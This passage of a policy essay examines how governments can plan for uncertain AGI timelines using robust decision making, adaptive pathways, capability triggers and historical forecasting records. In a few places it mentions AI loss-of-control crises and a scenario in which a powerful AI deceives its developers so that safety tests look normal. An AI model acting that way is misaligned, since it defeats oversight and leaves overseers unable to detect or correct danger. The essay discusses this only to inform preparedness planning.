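Negele and colleagues argue that preparing for fast progress builds abilities that remain useful if progress is slow, while preparing only for slow progress leaves Europe dangerously exposed. Their argument holds better for some preparations than for others. Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million, about €113 million. An EU body with the same budget would cost roughly 26 cents for each of the EU's 440 million people, and its staff would also be useful for regulating ordinary AI. A €200 billion computing programme would cost about €450 a person, and much of the equipment could be out of date before AGI arrived.

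Some of the other proposals would also be useful without AGI. The suggestions from RAND's game about AI and biological weapons include better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against natural epidemics (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for withholding measures that would help workers now.

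Delaying AI could be much more expensive. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025) compares a future with autonomous AI agents to one in which AI only assists people. Giving up autonomous agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. Plan A delays superintelligence rather than every autonomous system, so this estimate doesn't apply to it directly. People who believe a race would probably end in human extinction would consider the cost low, while those who think superintelligence is 50 years away would see little reason to accept it.

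Governments may also prepare for one vivid scenario and face a different one. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, players who believed that China had launched the attack wanted to mobilise against it, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help in locking down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible. A government that had rehearsed only for a Chinese attack might respond faster but do more harm if a rogue AI were responsible. The players partly got round the problem by looking for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

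Economic planners could make a similar mistake. If they picture AGI as the sudden end of office work, they might neglect less dramatic change, such as the slow spread of existing tools. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that even if AI had stopped improving in 2026, its spread through the economy would bring unprecedented change over the following years. Fiscal bodies expect far less change from that spread because firms take so long to reorganise.

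The most persuasive argument against waiting is that some preparations take longer than the warning is likely to last. Britain recruited a team of leading researchers for its AI institute within three months, so a government could perhaps delay that step until the evidence was stronger. It would have to start earlier on off switches for robots, because they protect people only after owners have replaced most of the older machines. Suppose a benefits agency needs three years to build a system for paying millions of displaced workers, and unemployment could rise sharply within a year. The agency has to begin at least two years before the rise starts, when unemployment figures will still look normal.

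This reasoning applies to any disaster that takes a long time to prepare for, so it can't show that AGI should take priority over a pandemic or a war. It does help a government decide what to start early. Designing the payment system would cost little, so even a small chance of AGI might justify it. Building the €200 billion computing programme would require much more confidence about when AGI will arrive and what computing it will need.

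## Choosing policies that work across many futures

A government would need some idea of when AGI will arrive before spending €200 billion on computing or closing half its law schools. Some advisers prefer to look for robust policies, which should work whenever AGI arrives. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), written at RAND, describes a method for finding such policies that analysts now call Robust Decision Making. American officials have since used similar methods on the Colorado River, and in 2026 researchers tried a version on AI crises.

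### Regret in three AI futures

Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a given future. Suppose ministers have to choose between three plans for education, benefits and investment. Under the trend plan, they assume AI will change the economy slowly, so they keep training people for today's occupations. Under the AGI-first plan, they cut long degrees and spend the money on computing and income support. Under the flexible plan, they keep most degree places but shorten the courses, and they design an income scheme but don't yet fully fund it.

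The table gives invented scores for how well the country does under each plan, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Slow AI | Steady AI | Fast AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 100 (0) | 60 (15) | 0 (100) | 100 |
| AGI-first | 50 (50) | 75 (0) | 100 (0) | 50 |
| Flexible | 85 (15) | 75 (0) | 70 (30) | 30 |

The best score with fast AI is 100. The flexible plan falls 30 points short of that, and the trend plan falls 100 points short. These shortfalls are called regrets. Under the minimax regret rule, ministers choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the flexible plan. They can apply the rule without giving any future a probability.

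The flexible plan also does well if they do use probabilities. Suppose they agree that steady AI has a 30 per cent chance but disagree about the rest. If p is the chance of fast AI, slow AI has a chance of 0.7 − p, and the average scores are:

trend plan = 100 × (0.7 − p) + 60 × 0.3 + 0 × p = 88 − 100p

AGI-first plan = 50 × (0.7 − p) + 75 × 0.3 + 100 × p = 57.5 + 50p

flexible plan = 85 × (0.7 − p) + 75 × 0.3 + 70 × p = 82 − 15p

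The flexible plan has the highest average when p is between about 7 and 38 per cent. Ministers who agree that the chance of fast AI is in that range can therefore vote for the same plan, even if one puts it at 10 per cent and another at 35 per cent.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues give similar advice in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), after reviewing AGI forecasts. They want planners to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to optimise around a single date. They also point out that two people who accept the same forecast may still choose different policies, because their aims and tolerance for risk differ. People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on a forecast.

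### From three futures to thousands

Real planners face far more than three futures, and Lempert and colleagues argue that any small set of scenarios will leave out important ones. They use a computer to test each policy in hundreds to millions of futures. Analysts first list the policies a government could adopt, the uncertainties it can't control, and the measures different people would use to judge the results. A computer model links the three. The analysts then propose a policy, run it through the futures, find those in which its regret is high, and work out what those futures have in common. They revise the policy to address the weakness and repeat the process.

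The book demonstrates this on the question of how to keep economies growing throughout the 21st century without ruinous pollution. Nobody knew how fast economies would grow or how quickly pollution per unit of output would fall without new policies. Lempert and colleagues tried 16 fixed policies, from doing nothing to a crash programme, and every one failed badly in many futures. The crash programme wasted money where pollution was going to fall anyway. A modest policy called Slight Speed-Up looked good when judged only by living standards in rich countries, but did terribly in many futures by a measure that covered the whole world and its environment.

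Slight Speed-Up also did well in versions of three scenarios that another research group had published. Anyone who tested it only against those would have adopted it, yet it failed in futures very close to one of them. British departments run the same risk when they use the Government Office for Science's five AI scenarios. A retraining scheme might work in all five and still fail if the job losses in one of them came two years sooner.

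Next, Lempert and colleagues tried a policy called No Increase, under which governments would do whatever it took to stop pollution per unit of output from rising after 2010. This worked well until a computer search found a future in which cleaning up in poor countries cost about ten times what it had in the past. Governments in that future stuck to the target and wrecked those countries' economies. So the researchers tried Safety Valve, which kept the same target but let governments miss it whenever the cost went above 1 per cent of GDP a year.

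The Safety Valve policy had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In its worst case, clean-up was so expensive that governments barely attempted it, and pollution led to waves of epidemics. A stricter policy with no limit on cost did better on average in the 51 futures, so someone still had to decide whether those futures were likely enough to matter.

Lempert and colleagues calculated how likely the 51 futures would have to be before the stricter policy became the better choice, instead of asking experts for the probability of each future. Each of the 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other 2,227, which would give the 51 a combined chance of roughly 18 per cent. A minister who put that chance at 3 per cent and another who put it at 15 would both keep Safety Valve. Probabilities enter only at the end of the process, when people just have to judge whether the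 combined chance is above or below that threshold.

The book doesn't recommend Safety Valve to real governments. Its model of the world economy is very simple, and colleagues at RAND stood in for the people such a policy would affect.

### The Colorado River

The US government has used the approach to help decide how to run the Colorado River's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, after the current rules expire in 2026. The river supplies water to about 40 million people in seven states and Mexico. Scientists expect it to get drier but don't agree on how much or how fast.

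The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, explains in its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) why it did not simply calculate the risk of a shortage. DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, the family of methods that includes Robust Decision Making. An estimate of risk, such as the percentage of model runs in which Lake Powell falls too low to generate electricity, depends heavily on the river flows that the analyst puts into the model. An analyst who assumed that the next 30 years would resemble the last 30 would get a different answer from one who assumed continued drying, and no one can show which assumption is right.

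The agency's staff put together 400 possible sequences of river flow, including conditions never recorded, and combined each with three starting reservoir levels to get 1,200 futures running to 2060. They tested five sets of operating rules in every future. For each goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, they ranked the sets of rules by the share of futures in which each set met the goal.

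They then looked for the conditions that made each set of rules fail. They tried 15 measures of flow, from the driest single year to the average over the whole period, and kept the one that best predicted failure. Under one set, called Supply Driven, Lake Powell is likely to drop below 3,500 feet if flows in any ten-year drought average less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The worst decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year.

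This finding is much more useful than a risk percentage. Officials can see from it, without a forecast of the 2040s, that the rules would probably fail in a repeat of a drought they have just lived through. An education ministry could use a similar finding about AI, for example that its retraining scheme fails if more than a tenth of office jobs disappear within two years. The ministry could then debate whether such rapid job losses are plausible, which is easier than debating the arrival of AGI.

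The analysis did not tell officials which rules to adopt. The Bureau of Reclamation's January draft, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), named no preferred option because the states and other users had not reached a consensus. It also warned that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs. The agency published the final version in July. According to RiverWare (2026), whose software the agency uses, that version again tested each option on 400 flow sequences. Reactions in the region appear to have been negative, judging by the headline of Cohen's *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan* (2026).

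The draft proposed rules for about 20 years, but in August 2026 the Interior Department (2026) settled on a broad ten-year framework, with detailed operating guidelines for 2027 and 2028 only. A computer can rank the options by how often each keeps the reservoirs full, but people have to decide whether farmers in Arizona or households in Colorado get less water. Ministers would face the same kind of choice if a plan for AI protected office workers at the expense of, for example, people who pay capital gains tax.

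### What a government must be able to do in an AI crisis

River planners have a physical model and long records of flow. Nobody has anything comparable for AI, so *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) relies on people's judgement. Armed forces and emergency agencies already use capability-based planning, asking what they must be able to do across many possible crises. Mengesha and colleagues argue that no one has yet applied it seriously to AI, and that it suits governments better than ranking AI risks by likelihood, as Britain does in its risk register.

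The researchers considered four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, seizure of power with the help of AI, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyber attacks. For each class, they chose three questions, each with two possible answers. For biological attacks, the questions were whether someone intends the outcome, whether that person is authorised to use the AI for this purpose, and whether many people or only a few have access to it. The answers give eight combinations per class, and the researchers looked for a scenario to match each one. Where several fitted, they chose the most severe. This gave them just under 30 scenarios.

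Any library is biased, so they publish the questions to let readers at least see how this one came about. In the 2000s, for example, American officials drew up a list of capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, so the capabilities suited terrorist attacks better than other emergencies.

The researchers define a capability as an action combined with a target, such as cutting off the computing power that a rogue AI is using. They listed 65. For each capability in each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions:

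- Does the crisis create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores, from 1 to 3, how much the capability would help and how much harm its use would cause. Governments can apply different rules to the same answers. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability is needed, helps at least partly and does no severe harm, while another might count only those in which the capability changes the course of the crisis.

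In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If that held up in a larger study, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk it was willing to take. It could, for instance, name a lead agency for each type of crisis and check that officials know whom to call at the AI companies, neither of which costs much.

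The ranking changed sharply when only decisive capabilities were counted. Containing AI systems already in use counted as decisive in 32 per cent of scenarios, the highest share, while mobilising institutions did so in just 4 per cent. Coordination seems to help in most crises but is rarely decisive.

Mengesha and colleagues also found that some crises require almost all the capabilities they rated. In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 were indispensable. In such a crisis, a government that has worked down a ranked list may gain little from the first few capabilities without the rest. If it had a 90 per cent chance of carrying out each of the 12 properly, and failures were independent, its chance of carrying out all 12 would be about 28 per cent (0.9^12). Biological and cyber crises were less demanding, partly because existing institutions could improvise more of the response.

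All these results are provisional. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of outside experts. The results for the worst cases rest on only seven scenarios, those counted as existential. A single rater would need to make 1,820 five-part assessments to rate all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative and offer the pilot as a demonstration of the method.

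Even in a larger study, the ratings would not measure how much a government would regret preparing for a crisis that never came, because every scenario in the library is a crisis. The researchers call a capability "no-regret" if it helps in a crisis without backfiring, which doesn't mean that the money would be well spent if AI progressed slowly. They checked their library against the five British scenarios and found that every crisis could occur in at least two of them, but most could not happen in Slow Burn. A finance minister would want to know what the preparations cost in that future too. The method can help a government decide which capabilities to build first, but not how much to spend on them, and the researchers accept that their coarse ratings don't allocate resources.

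### Which futures and which policies

Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports that some experts thought the flow estimates in the Colorado draft made too little allowance for climate change. If they are right, the reported share of the 1,200 futures in which the agency's rules meet their goals is too high. A figure such as "70 per cent of futures" depends on how many droughts the analyst includes, so the agency uses the percentages only to compare options, not as probabilities. Adding a hundred dry sequences would reduce the share of futures in which Supply Driven succeeds, but it would barely change the threshold for failure, which is how severe a drought those rules can withstand.

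How each policy is designed matters as much as which futures it is tested against. Brad Udall, a water and climate researcher, told Sentinel Colorado that the Supply Driven option was held back mainly because it limited cuts to 2.1 million acre-feet. With a limit of 3 or 4 million, he said, it would perform much like two of the better options. Officials might therefore reject a sound idea because of one badly chosen number. The same could happen to an income support plan that sets payments slightly too low.

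Defenders would reply that amending policies is part of the method, and that Udall was doing that. The Bureau of Reclamation had also put a version of its model online so that anyone could try. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies, and the tool played a major part in shaping one of the five options. As for the futures, Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include doubtful ones, since people can remove an absurd future later but can't examine one that nobody entered. This is a good answer where a model takes little effort to run, but a weaker one for the AI crisis library, where each new scenario requires another 65 assessments.

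### The trouble with minimax regret

Choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest can give strange results. Suppose the ministers in the invented example add a fourth future, a disaster in which the AGI-first plan scores 100, the flexible plan 20 and the trend plan 0. The flexible plan's largest regret rises to 80, so the rule now picks the AGI-first plan, whose largest regret is still 50. It does so even if the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Anyone who wants a particular plan to win therefore has a reason to invent a disaster in which that plan does much better than the others.

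Adding a plan that nobody wants can have a similar effect. In the example without the disaster, an adviser might propose betting everything on AGI, with scores of 0, 0 and 130. The ministers would never choose this plan, but it raises the best score with fast AI to 130. The flexible plan's largest regret becomes 60, and the AGI-first plan wins again.

The rule can also lead to a mediocre choice. If the flexible plan scored 60 in all three original futures, its largest regret would be 40, still the lowest of the three plans. But whatever probabilities ministers assigned to the futures, one of the other two plans would have a higher average score. A government that chose between those two at random, taking the trend plan 30 per cent of the time, could expect 65 with slow AI, 70.5 with steady AI and 70 with fast AI, all above 60. Advisers who recommend flexibility should have to show that the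 flexible plan is good, since in practice it may mean paying for two systems and running both badly.

Lempert and colleagues knew about several of these problems, which the statistician Leonard Savage had described in 1954. They use regret mainly to search for a policy's weaknesses, then ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the decision. This test handles the invented disaster well. Suppose that, if there is no disaster, the ministers give slow, steady and fast AI chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The flexible plan then averages 79 and the AGI-first plan 67.5. The ministers should switch only if the disaster has a probability of at least about 13 per cent, so they can safely ignore it at one in a million. But this test requires probabilities, so people who refuse to give any will find it hard to keep the extreme case from determining their choice.

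### When no one can score the plans

A more serious objection is that nobody can say what a plan would yield after a discontinuity. The model of the Colorado uses physics that will still hold in 2060, while a model of the economy is based on how wages, taxes and interest rates have behaved so far. Transformative AI could change all of these, and a score of 70 for the flexible plan with fast AI would then be little more than a guess.

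Lempert and colleagues tested Safety Valve against surprises by asking their RAND colleagues for events that might defeat it. The suggestions were a sudden technological advance, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares nothing for the things familiar to its ancestors. None of the three defeated the policy, but the technological advance weakened the case for it. Switching to another policy was now justified if the futures in which Safety Valve failed were at least five times as likely as the others, down from nearly ten. The researchers represented each surprise by changing a few features of the same simple model, and they concede that with more time or a better model their colleagues could probably have found something that defeated the policy.

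The best reply is that planners often need to know only which of their current options would turn out better, and this can be clear even when the scores are not. A country that can quickly pay people who have lost their jobs will probably cope better with rapid AI progress than one that can't, whatever happens to interest rates. The reply fails for decisions such as training more radiologists, which could be wise if AI makes them more productive and wasteful if it replaces them. Analysts can then model each case separately. If the better policy differs between the two models, they have at least found the question the decision depends on.

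A planner who looks only at regret would also treat the worst future of all as irrelevant to the choice. If an AI system escaped human control and every plan under consideration scored zero, each plan's regret would also be zero, because no plan would do better than any other. Lempert and colleagues met a milder version of this problem in Safety Valve's worst case, where even the best policy produced a dismal result. They advised looking for new policies, such as public health measures that would make people less vulnerable to pollution. For AI, that might mean adding policies that make the catastrophe less likely, including the slower development that some of the AGI-first advisers want. If no such policy exists, or the country is too small to carry it out, the method offers no further help in that future.

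Even in milder futures, a plan may be robust only if governments change it in time. All 16 fixed policies in the book failed, and Safety Valve did better because governments dropped the target once it became too expensive. Similarly, the flexible plan in the invented example can score 70 with fast AI only if ministers notice what is happening and start paying for the income scheme at full scale. Mengesha and colleagues' method helps a government choose which capabilities to hold, but not when to invest in them.

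## Plans that change course at agreed signals

Ministers are more likely to act in time if they agree beforehand what they will watch and what they will do when it changes. Flood planners work like this because their walls and barriers take decades to build, while the sea rises at an uncertain speed. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) turned the practice into a general method. Robust Decision Making helps a government find a policy that does well in many futures. The pathways method adds a sequence of policies and the conditions for moving from one to the next.

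### Mapping the routes

Planners begin by defining success. In Haasnoot and colleagues' main example, a Dutch water plan succeeds if it prevents floods for 100 years, keeps water shortages to about one a decade and does not harm nature. Planners then work out when each possible measure would stop being good enough, which Haasnoot and colleagues call its sell-by date. A dyke might cope with half a metre of sea-level rise, for instance, which could arrive in 2060 or in 2100. The sell-by date only has to be roughly right, such as 50 years from now, give or take ten.

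Next, planners draw the possible sequences much like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends where the measure stops working, and interchanges show which other measures could take over. In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Measures A and D would each work for the rest of the century in every scenario, but B would last only about five years. C would also last the century, except in one scenario where planners would have to switch again. A government might still choose C if it cost much less and switching later was easy.

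Switching can be hard, so planners look for first steps that keep other routes open. They face this problem at the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that drains into the sea. As the sea rises, engineers could let the lake rise with it behind higher dykes, or keep the lake at its present level and pump the water out. Only the first option would store extra water for dry summers.

Finally, planners choose signposts, which are indicators to watch, and triggers, which are the indicator values at which agreed actions start. The action may be a small correction, or a full reassessment if the plan's assumptions no longer hold.

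Haasnoot and colleagues heavily simplified their Dutch example and call it a first, tentative test. They acknowledge that watching one plan can't prove a planning method works, because nobody can see how a different plan would have done in the same place.

### The Thames and the Dutch delta

London has used such a plan since 2012. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), planners assumed the sea would rise by 90 centimetres by 2100, but made the plan adaptable to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The table combines the thresholds in *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) with the agency's original and current deadlines. An "extreme water level" is one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

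| Step | Threshold | Original deadline | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Thames Barrier | Extreme water level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide the barrier's future | None; depends on time needed to plan and build | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have an improved or new barrier working | Extreme water level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |

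The limit of 50 closures exists because engineers need time between closures to maintain the barrier. With higher walls upstream, they can let more high tides through and close it less often.

Officials check the estuary every five years and update the plan every ten. The first full review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), covered ten indicators, including river flows, wall condition and public attitudes to flooding. The sea at Southend had risen by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. Officials can respond to such findings by moving the deadlines without changing the required wall heights.

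The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the two largest changes. Officials brought the upstream work forward by 15 years and the decision on the barrier forward by ten, although London still needs the result by the same date, 2070. They did this to leave enough time for planning and approval, so the original plan had probably allowed too little time for the government's own procedures.

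The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier. To keep all seven open until they choose one, officials need rights to land for each, even though many other people want to build in the estuary.

Dutch researchers have gone further in separating thresholds from dates. *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), a letter to parliament from the infrastructure minister, explains that they studied fixed amounts of sea-level rise, from half a metre to five metres. Pumps will have to replace natural drainage at the port of IJmuiden once the sea has risen about 0.4 metres, and at the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the IJsselmeer, once it has risen 0.8 to 1 metre. These findings still hold when climatologists revise their scenarios and the expected dates change.

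The Dutch also watch for change more often than the British. A panel, described in the Delta Programme's *Signal Group*, advises every year on whether new developments justify amending the plan, and officials review the whole course every six years. In September 2026 the latest review concluded that the present course could not continue. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) reports that the climate is changing faster than planners foresaw, and that preparations to replace the Maeslant storm barrier near Rotterdam must start now. In a letter, the minister expects the replacement to take place between 2070 and 2100.

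A review can identify what a country needs without providing the money. The Dutch delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, wants spending on water to rise from about 1 per cent of GDP to at least 2 per cent (DutchNews, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026), but no trigger in the plan can raise that money by itself.

### How much warning is enough

Both countries start early because a response arrives in time only if

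warning time ≥ decision time + building time

Suppose a government gets 18 months' warning that many office workers will lose their jobs to AI. It needs 12 months to pass a law creating an income scheme and then 24 months to build the payment system. That makes 36 months, so the first payments go out 18 months late.

If parliament had passed the law beforehand, with payments to start at an agreed trigger, the scheme would be only six months late. If officials had also done the first six months of building work, such as writing the specification and choosing a contractor, it would be on time.

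Officials can use the warning time only once they recognise the signal. If statisticians publish job figures three months late, and ministers wait for two bad quarters before they believe them, up to nine of the 18 months will have passed. Officials would then need to do 27 of the 36 months' work in advance.

### What officials could watch

A government could define its thresholds for AI by the size of the change rather than its date, as the Dutch did for the sea. For illustration, existing job centres might cope while fewer than 2 per cent of office jobs disappeared each year, and a larger retraining programme might cope with up to 5 per cent. Beyond that, many people would need long-term income support. A sensible first step would be to pay a small training grant through the system that might later have to pay millions of people. The grant would help people now and make it easier to switch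 to income support later.

The signals below are also invented, but each covers a different stage, from what AI can do to what happens to workers.

| Signal | Action it could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably completes week-long office tasks in tests | Finish designing the income scheme; review plans for new university places | Tests differ from real work |
| AI agents handle a tenth of insurance claims without human review | Require insurers to keep enough trained staff to take over | Shows the change in only one industry |
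| Hiring of junior office staff falls 20% below trend for two quarters | Start payments and expand retraining | Comes late; a recession could also cause it |
| AI does most of the research at a leading AI company | Review the plan monthly; put crisis teams on standby | Government depends on the company's data |

The research signal could matter most, because AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the warning from all the other signals. It is also hard to interpret. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the research nonprofit METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but had no decisive evidence. The public version of METR's study was heavily redacted. A government that wanted to use this signal would first need a legal right to see such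 data, which it could also arrange in advance.

### A capability signal and its limits

Capability tests can give the earliest warning, because AI has to be able to do a job before firms can hand it over. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. For software engineering, the Government Office for Science puts it at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026.

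Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings. Over 23 months, that is one doubling roughly every three months, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's own fit to models released since 2023 gives a doubling about every 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158.

The 12-hour figure is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks, researchers often had to guess how long people would need for them, and the best models could already do most of the test. METR first put the model at about 14.5 hours and corrected this in March. A government with a trigger set at 14 hours would have started its response and then learnt that the corrected estimate was below the threshold.

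METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remains exponential on some tasks, but that models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

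AI's performance at work can lag well behind its test results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

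These limits make the time horizon a poor trigger for expensive action, such as paying out benefits, but it can still work well for starting cheap preparation, where a false alarm does little harm.

Even then, officials would have to set the trigger far below the level that worries them. For a measure that doubles at a steady rate:

trigger value = critical value / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

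Suppose a government wants its income scheme ready by the time AI can complete month-long tasks, or about 160 working hours. If the scheme takes 36 months to prepare and the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, that length will double nine times during preparation. The government therefore has to start work when AI can complete tasks of about 19 minutes. The best models probably passed that point in autumn 2024, when few ministers would have seen it as a reason to redesign the benefits system. If the doubling time is three months, the trigger falls to about 2 minutes.

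If the government has already done most of the work and needs only six more months, the trigger rises to 57 hours with the slower doubling and 40 with the faster. So preparing in advance lets the government wait for stronger evidence and makes a mistake about the pace of AI much less harmful.

### Triggers that AI developers have set themselves

AI developers already use triggers, in what they call if-then commitments. A company names a dangerous capability (the "if") and the security or safety measures it will take when a model has it (the "then"). As Mengesha and colleagues note, this lets a company decide in advance who will act and how, without predicting when they will need to.

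These commitments are weaker than the Thames plan. The water level at Southend is public, but outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed a company's threshold. Published thresholds also differ substantially between companies, and a company that keeps a demanding promise may fall behind rivals that made none. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to harmonise, check and enforce the commitments.

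Enforcing a company's commitment might keep a dangerous model off the market, but governments would still have to pay unemployed clerks and decide how many accountants their countries should train. For those tasks, a government needs triggers that bind its own departments, and it has to decide well beforehand who will act and with what authority and money.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that when public bodies use AI, new capabilities or a pattern of incidents should automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Officials would also revisit the rules every three to six months. Xavier gives no threshold values and has not tested the framework. China's employment plan requires officials to monitor AI's effect on jobs. To make this monitoring a trigger, they would also have to agree in advance which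 figures would lead to which actions.

### Whether a method made for rising seas can keep up

At the recent rate, the sea would rise by about 11 centimetres between the 2040 decision on the Thames Barrier and its 2070 deadline. Officials can foresee most of the rise even if it speeds up. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than 30,000-fold in the five years between the Thames plan's checks. Governments can deal with this part of the problem fairly easily by checking more often, since the horizon would grow less than threefold between half-yearly reviews.

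Laws and payment systems are harder to speed up, so it is best to prepare the slow parts in advance. A parliament can debate emergency powers before an emergency, and a ministry can recruit AI specialists who do other useful work until they are needed. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, raters judged that governments could rarely use the capabilities they needed in time unless they had prepared those capabilities beforehand. This supports preparing early, although the pilot was small.

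A law that lets ministers shut down data centres or suspend employment rules when a test result passes a threshold would give them a reason to influence the test. Parliament could reduce that risk by having an independent body run the tests and by making the powers expire after a few months unless it renewed them. These safeguards would slow the government's response, but much less than writing the law from scratch would.

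Prepared responses may also fit the wrong event. Flood planners know roughly what a higher sea will do to a wall, but an income scheme designed for clerks might do little for lorry drivers if AI displaced them first. Officials can allow for this by preparing what many responses would need, such as accurate payment records and authority to spend money quickly, and leaving the details until the signals are clearer.

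The method is weakest when the signals are unreliable. In the British Take-Off scenario, a powerful AI system deceives its developers, so safety tests might look normal until it was too late to act. A government that takes this possibility seriously would need some protections in place before any signal appears, such as limits on which critical systems AI may control. Officials are more likely to see signals of gradual changes such as job losses, provided they chose the right ones to watch.

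## How well planners foresaw technological change

Agreed signals only help if planners are watching the right things, which depends partly on how well they foresee technology. Planners can miss a technology altogether, expect it at the wrong time, misjudge its effects on the economy and people's lives, or get all of this right and still not act. Better experts might reduce the first three errors, but they would do little to prevent the last.

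### Japan's expert surveys

Japan has an unusually long official record of technology forecasts that anyone can check. Since 1971, the government has polled experts about every five years on what science and technology will achieve over the following 30 years. In these Delphi surveys, described in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), experts get a list of topics, such as the development of an HIV vaccine, and estimate how important each one is and when it will be achieved. The organisers then show them a summary of everyone's answers and ask again, and some respondents move towards the majority. The published date is the median answer.

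In 2009, twelve expert panels scored the topics from the first five Delphi surveys as fully, partly or not realised. They judged about 70 per cent to be at least partly realised. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), which has long worked on the surveys, also gives the scores each survey received when it was nearly 20 years old.

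| Survey | Year checked | Topics in survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the successes are partial, and "partly realised" is a generous category. 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) applies it to topics with several elements of which only some came true, and to vaguely defined topics that came true to some degree. In 1992, for example, experts expected that by 2017 someone would develop AI that mimics the brain's thought processes. The panel scored this as partly realised by the end of 2009, 13 years before ChatGPT, and a minister would have learnt very little from that score about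 what computers could do.

The share of fully realised topics fell from 28 to 10 per cent, but this may reflect a change in the questions rather than worse forecasting. The organisers had begun to ask more about whether technologies would spread through society, and less about whether someone would develop them. Topics about spread rose from 19 per cent of the first survey to 27 per cent of the fifth. Because spread depends on social conditions, panels find it hard to judge and often settle on "partly". The topics from 1992 that fully came true were also ones that experts had considered important, whereas many important topics from 1971 had not come true.

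The 2023 study covered 1,596 topics from the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001. Researchers looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles, then asked experts about the topics they couldn't settle. The result was again about 70 per cent. This steady figure may reflect the organisers' choice of topics as much as the experts' skill, since choosing easier topics could raise it.

The score also covers only what was on the list. If nobody thought of a technology, its arrival can't lower the score.

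### AI disappears from the list

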